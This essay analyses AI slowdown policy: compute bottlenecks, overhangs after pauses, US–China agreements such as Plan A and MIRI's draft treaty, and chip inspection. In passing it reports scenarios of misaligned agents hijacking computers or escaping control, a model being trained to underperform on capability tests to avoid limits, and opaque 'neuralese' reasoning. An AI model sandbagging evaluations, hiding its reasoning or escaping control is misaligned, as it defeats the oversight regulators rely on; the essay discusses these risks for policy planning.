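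Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value the limit is 5.7 times today's pace. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold, although they knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. Diminishing returns strengthen their case, because a company that has reached the limit needs more and more experiments for each improvement.

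Davidson doubts that estimates of ρ from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas automation could increase the labour available for AI research by many orders of magnitude. Their data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median one. Over longer periods, estimates of ρ come closer to zero because firms learn to organise their work around whatever they have plenty of. Automated researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks.

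Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments more than they need compute, and that better algorithms let them run more experiments on the same chips. A critic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Davidson points out that algorithmic progress should then have slowed over the past decade, but it did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the number of experiments of that size that the world could run fell.

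Some historical evidence also supports the critics. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs, appeared in 2019. Epoch AI notes that its benefits were not immediately apparent because researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem. It later became important in large models. An automated laboratory with few chips could miss methods like this one. But the analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Scher cites found that about half of their new methods needed less computing capacity than eight chips provide. Some kinds of research probably face a severe bottleneck and others hardly any. Davidson expects AI researchers to choose the kinds that need the least compute.

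Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, bottlenecks would have little effect early in an explosion but might stop it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He made these estimates in 2025, before there was much evidence from inside the companies.

Some of that evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This counts against a severe bottleneck at the present level of automation. But Anthropic was rapidly adding compute at the time, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if compute were capped.

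METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli disputes this figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). When AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas, and that compute causes some of the acceleration. Tadepalli illustrates this with an equation in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute, and he takes this as a reason to favour limits on research compute. In his equation, cutting compute tenfold reduces research effort 2.8-fold, close to the 2.5-fold reduction that researchers estimated.

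The dispute also affects the choice of measure. Suppose automation gives a company a thousand times today's research labour. The table applies Davidson's equation to a tenfold cut in compute with labour unchanged, and to a waiting period that halves effective labour with compute unchanged. The pace is relative to today's.

| ρ | Pace without limits | Pace after a tenfold compute cut | Reduction from the cut | Reduction from the waiting period |
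|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 89% | 5% |
| −0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 85% | 14% |
| 0 | 32 | 10 | 68% | 29% |

If compute is a severe bottleneck, a compute limit is very effective and a waiting period does almost nothing. If it is not, the waiting period helps more, and the compute limit still cuts the speed of research by two-thirds, though research continues at ten times today's pace. A real compute cut would do somewhat more than the table shows, because automated researchers also need chips to run on. A government that is unsure how severe the bottleneck is has good reason to start with a compute limit and add a waiting period in case automated research needs fewer experiments than the critics expect. Companies could help measure the bottleneck by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute for a few months and letting outside evaluators compare the results.

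## Choosing when to start, and what happens when limits are lifted

Some months of delay are much more useful than others, although estimates of delay count them all equally. A month gained in 2023 would have gone into studying models too weak to show the dangers of later ones, while a month gained after AI has taken over a company's research may come too late for anyone to act on what they learn. Calero uses the term "critical window" for the levels of capability between these two stages, just before AI becomes seriously dangerous, when preparation achieves the most.

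Each risk has its own window when slowing AI would be most useful. For misalignment, this is when researchers can experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones and get a lot of help from AI. For mass unemployment, it might begin when AI starts to displace workers, because politicians would then be most willing to pay for measures such as a basic income. These windows open and close gradually, and people may not know when they are in one.

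The idea of a "surgical pause" predates the term. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes, among the reasons people give for not slowing AI early, that the best strategy might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work. In the 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten describes, supporters of a surgical pause wanted to pause just before AI became dangerous, for almost as long as their lead over less careful developers allowed.

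### Shifting the curve or stretching it

Calero argues that a short early pause delays the critical window without lengthening it. In an invented example, the time horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, as in METR's November figures, and the critical window runs from 100 to 400 hours.

| Policy | Months until the window opens | Months inside it |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6.8 | 7.2 |
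| Six-month pause now, then normal progress | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Six-month pause now, then progress 1.5 times as fast | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| No limit until the window opens, then half speed | 6.8 | 14.4 |

The third row allows for companies catching up after the pause. They still leave the window later than they would have without a pause, but they pass through it faster, so researchers lose time inside the window, when it matters most. According to Calero, a longer or stricter pause increases this loss, while a longer gap between the pause and the window reduces it, because the burst of progress can end before the window opens. A limit that covers the whole window avoids the problem by slowing progress while the window is open.

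This argument applies to work that depends on having capable models. But legislators and security engineers can use the months before the window opens, and the early pause nearly doubles that time. A longer window also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model and other developers more time to catch up. If researchers eventually learn all they can from models at one level, Calero would let capabilities rise a little before slowing them again.

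### How an overhang builds up

When a limit holds back one input to AI, the others usually keep improving. The chips and methods that go unused under the limit form an overhang, which allows faster progress than usual once the limit ends. The size of the overhang depends on what the government limits.

A cap on training runs leaves most inputs to AI development unrestricted. Manufacturers keep delivering better chips, so the same money could pay for a larger run each month. Researchers keep experimenting and finding better methods, so each computing operation achieves more. These methods also raise the profit that companies expect from a large run, so investors will put more money into the first one after the cap ends. Companies can use some of the methods in runs below the cap, but must wait until it ends to use those that help only very large models.

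A cap on research compute slows the search for methods too, because it leaves less compute for experiments. But it does not stop companies from buying chips to serve customers, and they can switch those chips to research when the cap ends. A company that had cut capability research from 64% of its compute to 15% could more than quadruple the compute for that research within days, even without the chips it had added during the cap. The AI Futures Project calls such compute "dry tinder", and worries most about the case where an international agreement breaks down.

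A limit on chip production slows both training and research, and it leaves the smallest stock of unused chips. But it takes the longest to work, because existing chips keep running. If chip sales have been growing steadily at 2.5-fold a year, freezing production at today's rate would still add about 90% to all the computing power sold so far in the first year of the freeze. Calero opposes limits on chip factories on the grounds that they would do overwhelming damage to the rest of the economy.

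An overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more groups can afford to break the limit, and each gains more by doing so. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly during a pause that reduces research, though automated research could have the opposite effect.

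### The jump after a one-year cap

Suppose a law caps training runs for one year at the size of the largest run so far. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Without the law, the largest run grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate at which ronbodkin projects that compute will grow.
- Companies keep buying chips at that rate during the cap, and can use all of them for one run when it ends.
- Methods improve 3.5-fold a year without the law and 2.5-fold under it, because researchers cannot test ideas at the largest scale.
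- AI does not speed up research any further.

The table shows the effective compute of the largest training run a company could start on each date, with the run at the beginning set to 1. The last column covers a stricter law that forbids training any new frontier model for a year, with the simplifying assumption that methods still improve 2.5-fold.

| Start of the run | No law | One-year cap | One-year ban |
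|---|---|---|---|
| First day of the limit | 1 | 1 | None allowed |
| Last day of the limit | 9.8 | 2.5 | None allowed |
| Day after the limit ends | 9.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

When the cap ends, the largest possible run jumps from 2.5 to 7.0. Without the law, a rise of that size would take about five months. After the ban, the best existing model is still at 1, so the next one is a sevenfold jump, equal to about ten months of ordinary progress. In both cases, companies end up less than two months behind where they would have been, so the law leads to a year of weaker models but very little lasting delay.

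The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If companies bought fewer chips during the cap, so that the largest possible run grew only 1.7-fold, the jump would be worth less than three months and the lasting delay would be about four and a half months. A government could also spread out the jump by raising the cap gradually. To return to the old trend over the following year, it would have to let training compute grow about 19% a month instead of the usual 9%.

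### Whether investment would survive a pause

Analysts disagree about whether companies would keep buying chips during a limit. Calero expects a six-month pause to leave nearly the full overhang, because it would barely affect chip makers. A five-year limit would reduce demand for chips, and chip makers would improve their products more slowly because they learn by producing in volume. But companies are already short of compute, so they might keep buying every chip they can get.

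In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. wolajacy attributes most recent progress to rising investment, which depends on momentum and is hard to restart once investors are scared off. wolajacy therefore opposes a pause, believing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

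A critic of pauses cannot give full weight to both the risk that investment collapses and the risk of a jump when limits are lifted, because a collapse would prevent most of the jump. A collapse is most likely if the pause is long or has no clear end. For a short pause, the jump seems the more likely problem, since companies would expect to need their chips again within months.

### Saving political will for later

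If a government can sustain only a short slowdown, it has good reason to wait until the slowdown would help most. Davidson thinks the willingness to pause is limited and can be used up. He would rather have an international pause in two years than one now, because AI could do much more of the safety research by then. He would still prefer a world that was about to pause to the present one.

Davidson tentatively guesses that a later pause could be ten times as valuable as one now. If that is right and a government can manage only one pause, waiting is better when the chance that it will act in time exceeds one in ten. If current models are already near the window, a later pause might be worth only twice as much, and the chance would have to exceed one in two.

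A pause planned for late in AI development could also disappoint, even if it began on schedule. Developers can most easily train AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding. If AI became good at persuasion but remained poor at strategy or philosophy, researchers who had waited for its help might get convincing but wrong answers. Davidson acknowledges the problem but thinks AI systems have been fairly good at these subjects so far.

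### Starting before anyone can see the window

A government that plans to wait needs a signal for when to start. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing makes sense by the time AI fully automates coding. It defines that point as when companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. In August 2026, its members' median forecasts for reaching that point ranged from 2027 to 2030. A government that relied on the latest forecast could start years too late.

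Evaluators may also become unable to tell how capable models are. Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out in August that METR could not evaluate models' autonomy beyond 13 hours. METR needed harder tasks before it could report 27-hour horizons in November.

Laws also take time. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Amodei's earlier plan to begin with transparency laws and add binding rules once there was more evidence. Amodei expected powerful AI within one or two years, which left little time to legislate in stages. His November outline partly answers this criticism by including speed limits, but the timetable is still tight. SB 27's cap would begin in April 2027, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January.

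Early limits also give officials and companies practice. Calero sees a case for introducing a weak limit early, because people would accept it more easily and officials could tighten it later. A narrow law, such as a mild cap on research compute, would also ease worries that officials might overuse their power.

Some people want to stop now. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in August that nobody at a frontier company should be doing capabilities research, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. By December, Lifland also wanted a pause as soon as possible.

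### How little time may remain

Several forecasts from autumn 2026 put the danger within about a year. In September, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

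In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. In many cases where the leading company fails to solve alignment, preventing a catastrophe would require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months of November 2026. Jurkovic therefore recommends persuading the companies directly or lobbying California. He would turn to the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

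These forecasts are less independent than they look, because METR's report on Anthropic prompted many of them. Mowshowitz notes that many people are sceptical, and ronbodkin's model does not expect AI to outperform top experts until February 2029. But a government does not have to believe the short forecasts to prepare for them. If it gives them a one-in-three chance, a law that takes effect in mid-2028 has about a one-in-three chance of coming too late. Imposing a mild limit in 2027 and then finding the forecasts wrong would do much less harm than acting too late, and officials could relax the limit.

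### Fixed pauses

A fixed pause is the easiest limit to write and to inspect. The AI Futures Project would use one as a stopgap until regulators were ready to let training resume under other limits. But a fixed pause ends on a set date, whatever researchers have learned, and releases the whole overhang at once. A short pause may not delay anything. According to Astral Codex Ten, most people in the 2023 debate thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway.

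A company can set a fixed date and leave room to extend it. Anthropic postponed its next large training run by six weeks to secure its weights and improve its alignment work, and it could extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can therefore set a company back considerably while gaining little time for everyone else. Lifland estimates the gain in this case at only two to three days.

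Calero generally prefers limits that officials can adjust, but thinks a full pause could be right if harm rises suddenly with capability, if there are no reliable warning signs, if safety work gains little from more capable models, or if people need so long to prepare that nothing less would give them enough time.

### Caps that change on a schedule

A cap that rises each year releases some of the overhang with each increase. It also lets researchers deal with problems as they appear in each new model, which is why Davidson thinks a slowdown is probably better than a pause that causes the same total delay. Companies can plan around a published schedule, and regulators do not have to make a new decision every few months.

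The schedule has to account for improvements in methods. Suppose a government wants effective compute to grow fivefold a year instead of 9.8-fold. If methods improve 3.5-fold a year, it can raise the cap on training runs by a factor of 5/3.5, or about 43%, each year. If it wants only threefold growth, it has to lower the cap by 14% a year. Carlsmith suggests that compute limits could become stricter over time to offset algorithmic progress.

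A wrong estimate of how fast methods improve can defeat the schedule. If methods actually improve tenfold a year, a cap that rises 43% allows effective compute to grow 14-fold, more than the growth the government set out to slow. Officials therefore need to compare the schedule with what new models can do.

### Limits tied to measured capability

A limit can instead tighten when tests show that AI has reached a certain level. IFP proposes "if-then" pacing, in which the government identifies kinds of automated AI research that would pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives for companies to move resources to other work. Like the nine-month rule, this should be acceptable to people who doubt that AI will automate its own research.

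The AI Futures Project would adjust companies' compute allocations using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The group would keep some tests private and also test unreleased models. A company might train a model to do badly on the tests to avoid a stricter limit. The group thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the model further on AI research tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research. Calero would also track how much AI raises researchers' productivity and how much compute companies use to run AI in their own research.

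A government that relies on thresholds has to specify what follows when a model crosses one, and give someone outside the company the power to enforce it. The companies' own thresholds show that measurement is not enough. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that each had once promised to stop or delay its work if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI had just declared that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but was not interested in an extended pause and still planned to release the model soon.

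Regulators also have to set the threshold below the level they fear, because AI keeps improving while they measure and decide. Suppose evaluators need two months to test a model and a regulator needs three more to act. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 2.6-fold in those five months. To act before models reach 400 hours, the regulator has to set the threshold at about 150 hours. Calero suggests automatic circuit breakers, which would remove most of the regulator's three-month delay, or a planned schedule of limits that applies unless officials override it. With an automatic rule and the same two months of testing, the threshold could be about 270 hours.

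## Rivals, and international agreements that hold back chips or software

A government that slows its own developers has to consider what developers elsewhere will do. Critics of acting alone argue that a leading country would only use up its lead. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies did not, China would catch up within months, and dangerous systems would arrive almost as soon as they would have without the pause, perhaps under a less careful government. The United States would gain a few months of safety research and lose much of its influence over what happens next.

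Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty that would ban some AI research, accept most of this argument. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

### How an American slowdown affects China

This argument assumes that China's AI progress does not depend on America's. The essay *America First* questions that assumption, because some people who warn that China would overtake the United States also say that Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If they do, slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too, even without a treaty. *America First* calls this speculation. The evidence offered for copying is mostly social media posts, some about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Chinese teams have also invented methods that American companies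 now use, so they would keep making some progress on their own.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that the United States led China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models to learn from and no newer methods to steal. These figures imply that a halt would slow China to between one-third and two-thirds of its present speed.

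Suppose the United States leads China by six months of ordinary progress, and China moves at half the ordinary pace while the United States stands still. China then closes the gap by half a month every month. The United States could halt for 12 months before China drew level, or for eight if it wanted to keep a two-month lead.

Slowing down instead of halting makes the lead last longer but may not delay AI any more than a halt would. If American developers worked at half speed, China would have some new models to copy and might work at three-quarters speed. China would then catch up in 24 months, and the United States would have given up 12 months of progress, the same as if it had halted for a year.

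Amodei wants at least a year for safety research, and the AI Futures Project thinks researchers need much longer. China could respond to an American slowdown by investing more. If American companies kept selling access to models that are already ahead of China's, Chinese companies could keep learning from them. American companies could instead slow their public releases more than their internal research. That would protect their lead, but their internal systems would become dangerous about as early as they would without a slowdown.

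The AI Futures Project favours a domestic slowdown even without an agreement. China might follow the example because it also wants AI to be safe, and American officials would gain experience they could use in a later treaty. If China seemed about to become dominant, the United States could speed up again. To do that in time, American officials would have to know how close China was to dominance, taking into account any work it kept secret.

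### What a joint agreement adds

An agreement between the United States and China would remove the closest rival. If nobody enforced limits elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades, whereas the United States acting alone could gain about a year.

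Such an agreement would take longer to set up, since the two governments would have to agree on limits and on auditors they both trust. Without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips until inspectors had reliable ways to check what the chips were doing.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China both have selfish reasons to agree to a slowdown, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and AI agents that escape control would hurt both countries, whichever one built the AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, China has a further reason to agree, because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position.

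### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The policy is the group's Plan A, which its authors recommend as the least bad plan they know of, without predicting that anyone will adopt it. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the plan works like this:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that design and make them may sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send inspectors.
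2. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of them.
3. The owners move these chips to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's.
4. In the early 2030s, companies train new models there, below a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the models.
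5. In the mid-2030s, developers stop at about the level of the most gifted humans. They keep these systems confined to guarded data centres and put them to work on alignment.
6. Governments allow superintelligence only once they are very confident that they can align it, which the scenario places around 2040.

Most of the improvement in steps 4 and 5 comes from more chips. Companies must publish their research, and the Consortium, through which the countries run the deal, decides which new methods are too dangerous to use.

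Plan A allows AI to keep improving because it doubts that a complete halt would last. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. If an AI treaty collapsed after a 30-year halt, the race would resume where it had stopped. Hidden chips add to the urgency, since the AI Futures Project calculates that a country that hid 1.5% of its compute could still reach an intelligence explosion with it, though this would take more than a decade. Cheaper chips and better methods will also eventually make it impossible for inspectors to police dangerous training.

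Rapid growth in legal compute would also make a secret project a smaller share of total compute. If legal compute grew 100-fold and the number of hidden chips stayed the same, their share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.015%. Scher and colleagues object that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since a secret project with enough chips to build superintelligence can do so however many chips everyone else has. The relative size matters more if legal projects could use their much greater compute to detect a secret project or defend against it.

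Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to deter cheating. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running. If one country breaks the deal, the other withdraws permission and destroys the violator's data centres.

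### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The AI Futures Project discusses a similar halt as an alternative to its own proposal and calls it Plan S. MIRI's draft from November 2025 sets four rules for training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Illegal, apart from approved exceptions such as medical AI |
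| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with advance approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Illegal |

The last rule covers models already above the main limit. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 of them, many of which anyone could download. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop developers from improving them much.

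An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts when its members agree. A technical body runs inspections and proposes changes to the limits, which either country can veto. In an emergency, the body's director can change a limit for up to 30 days without waiting for the Council.

The draft gives member countries 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Owners may keep their chips, and most large data centres can stay where they are. Each country updates its register of chips at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any. If inspectors cannot verify what a group of chips is doing, the operator must switch it off. Inspectors also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council can cap annual production.

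Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily reach the reporting threshold but would struggle to reach the banned level.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to new AI chips and the machines that make them. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work themselves. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could take part without signing. It already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

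Negotiators would probably now have to start with a lower limit than the draft's 10^24 FLOP. If methods improve between 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, a training run of that size in December 2026 can match one of roughly 4 to 12 × 10^24 FLOP from November 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that the drafters considered close to the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could now match it within the limit.

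The draft's focus on training is a harder problem. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. METR's findings on Anthropic suggest that by late 2026 models could. Inspectors would therefore also have to check whether finished models were doing AI research, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive controls.

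### Disagreements between the parties

Both plans depend on two rivals making decisions together. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether Plan A is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and objects that it has no procedure for settling a dispute before one side destroys the other's data centres.

MIRI's draft includes a process for resolving disputes, and a deadlock in the Council leaves the limits as they are. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP also needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, so either can block it. Plan A requires more agreement because it raises the ceiling repeatedly. A rule that the ceiling stays put until both countries agree to raise it could reduce the danger from disagreement, though it would give great power to whichever country gained more from waiting.

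The terms may be harder to agree on than the procedure. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American advantage as containment.

AI Frontiers argues that the United States would give up less than it seems, because foreign states can already steal most of the companies' methods. This is persuasive for algorithms but not for chips, because in Plan A China also nearly catches up with the United States in compute, which it could not do by stealing files. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would also give up the American lead.

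### If Plan A breaks down

The most detailed objection to Plan A concerns the chips that would accumulate under it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal holds software back just short of an intelligence explosion while compute keeps growing, by about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and more slowly until 2040. Compute would grow roughly 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040.

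The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so it would make the explosion about 25 times as fast (5 × 5). The table shows the results for an explosion that would have taken a year with the original compute.

| Growth in compute during the deal | Speed of the explosion | Time it takes |
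|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 12 months |
| Twofold | 1.6× | 7 months |
| Tenfold | 5× | 2.4 months |
| 100-fold (2033) | 25× | 15 days |
| 10,000-fold (2040) | 625× | 14 hours |

The figure of five is uncertain. The AI Futures Model's range for a tenfold cut in chips is 3.5 to 8. If that range also applies to increases, a hundredfold increase in chips would make the explosion 12 to 64 times as fast, and it would last between six days and a month.

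More chips also cannot shorten every step of research. Suppose 5% of the original year goes to steps that take a fixed time, such as waiting for the result of a real-world test. The explosion would then take about a month with 100 times the compute, and 19 days instead of 14 hours with 10,000 times. The 2040 figure is therefore much less reliable than the 2033 figure. But even a month would leave governments very little time to respond.

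Unused software would make the jump larger, because a country that left the deal could immediately adopt every published method that the Consortium had banned. As chips spread, more companies and countries would also have enough compute for an intelligence explosion of their own. Each government would know that a rival might secretly reach superintelligence within weeks, and would be tempted to move first.

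How much this matters depends on what would happen without Plan A. If a normal intelligence explosion is almost certain to end in disaster, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the chips built under Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

### Whether countries would destroy the chips

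The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction as an answer to this danger. Forethought doubts that it would work, because inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and a five-day investigation would take up a third of a 15-day intelligence explosion. The other country would then have to destroy the data centres before the violator could defend them or copy its models elsewhere.

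Forethought worries most that governments would not carry out the threat to destroy a violator's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects an attack in return. In Plan A the same fear would discourage enforcement, because a country that destroyed its rival's data centres would expect to lose its own. The enforcing country might also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, because a violator that kept them could quickly rebuild.

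China would have another reason to hesitate. Under Plan A, China has 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps a reserve of chips that the other cannot destroy, equal to the amount it held before the deal. If both sides carried out their threats, China would fall from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy, and governments would be arming the technology that the treaty is meant to control.

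The AI Futures Project knew about the problem before it published Plan A. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, thinks that building so many data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern, inspections are reliable, and countries can be relied on to destroy the compute if the deal fails. If Forethought is right that the last condition does not hold, Plan A's case for adding chips fails by Larsen's own standard.

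### Holding back chips instead of software

Forethought's alternative is an agreement to stop building chip factories and adding compute, while letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. If the agreement failed, countries would not have a huge stock of new chips to accelerate with.

The main drawback is that software may be a less safe way to make AI more capable. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in readable language, but a shortage would put more pressure on them to use small, efficient models that reason in unreadable neuralese. Forethought considers this a serious problem, but notes that researchers will have to learn to align such models eventually. Under its plan they would have to do so earlier, with help from weaker AI.

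Software also leaks, so each advance made legally might help secret projects. The AI Futures Project's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if companies published their research, 47% if they published only redacted reports, and 14% even if researchers and auditors lived inside a sealed site. Forethought proposes improving security and favouring methods that work only at large scale or on specialised chips, so that a small secret project would gain less from stealing them.

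Forethought leans towards letting software advance before chips because it would then be easier to change course. If neuralese proved too hard to align, governments could allow more chips, though building them would take time. If they allowed more chips first and inspections proved unreliable, they would have to persuade owners to destroy enormously valuable property.

This is a good argument for delaying growth in chips until inspectors have shown that they can do their job. Instead of a complete freeze, negotiators could permit modest growth at first and allow more as inspections improved. By the rule in the table, doubling compute would shorten a one-year explosion to seven months, whereas a hundredfold increase would shorten it to 15 days.

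Limiting chips has a large economic cost. In Plan A's scenario, AI brings double- and even triple-digit annual growth, and governments use some of the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend. These benefits help persuade people to support the deal, so a treaty that allows fewer chips might make a breakdown less dangerous but more likely.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, a contributor to the scenario proposed heavily restricting compute while algorithms advance, which is close to Forethought's plan. The contributor thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. One of Plan A's authors replied that this was among about five plans that could compete with the published version, and said elsewhere that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

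MIRI's agreement restrains both chips and software, but it lets countries keep their existing chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that abandoned the deal might use those chips to build superintelligence quickly. If members had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the drafters decided that this extra safety was not clearly worth losing the use of present-day AI.

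### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can judge research. The table lists what they would examine under these proposals.

| What inspectors want to know | How they can check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Factory and sales records | Chips sold before the treaty |
| Where the chips are | Power use, satellite images, visits | Small clusters |
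| Whether chips are training a model | Network and power measurements, repeating a sample of declared jobs | Protecting private and military data |
| How a company trains its models | Code, training data, an approved list of methods | Recognising an important new method |
| What researchers are working on | Work logs, messages, interviews | Judging what the work will lead to |

The first of these checks is practical because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors could monitor its factories too.

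Smaller data centres are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their limit of 16 H100s is therefore partly aspirational. Governments could enforce it in stages, for example by requiring owners to declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within ten days and sites with more than 10,000 within the following 30 days.

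Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are doing. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but could not easily train a large model. Slow cables would not stop a finished model from doing AI research, though, so inspectors would also need to see some of the model's work.

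AI Frontiers proposes to solve this with "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of compute use. They could question employees and use AI to search for suspicious activity. To enforce a ban on fully automated AI research, they would start with the computing jobs that used the most compute, find out what each was for, and limit how long AI agents could work without supervision. To limit further training of existing models, they would examine the training data and measure how much more capable each model became.

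AI Frontiers argues that verifying an international agreement needs no new technology, because companies already record most of the necessary information. It points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. Plan A's inspections, by contrast, depend on monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to prepare. Governments could start with human inspectors and add the equipment later.

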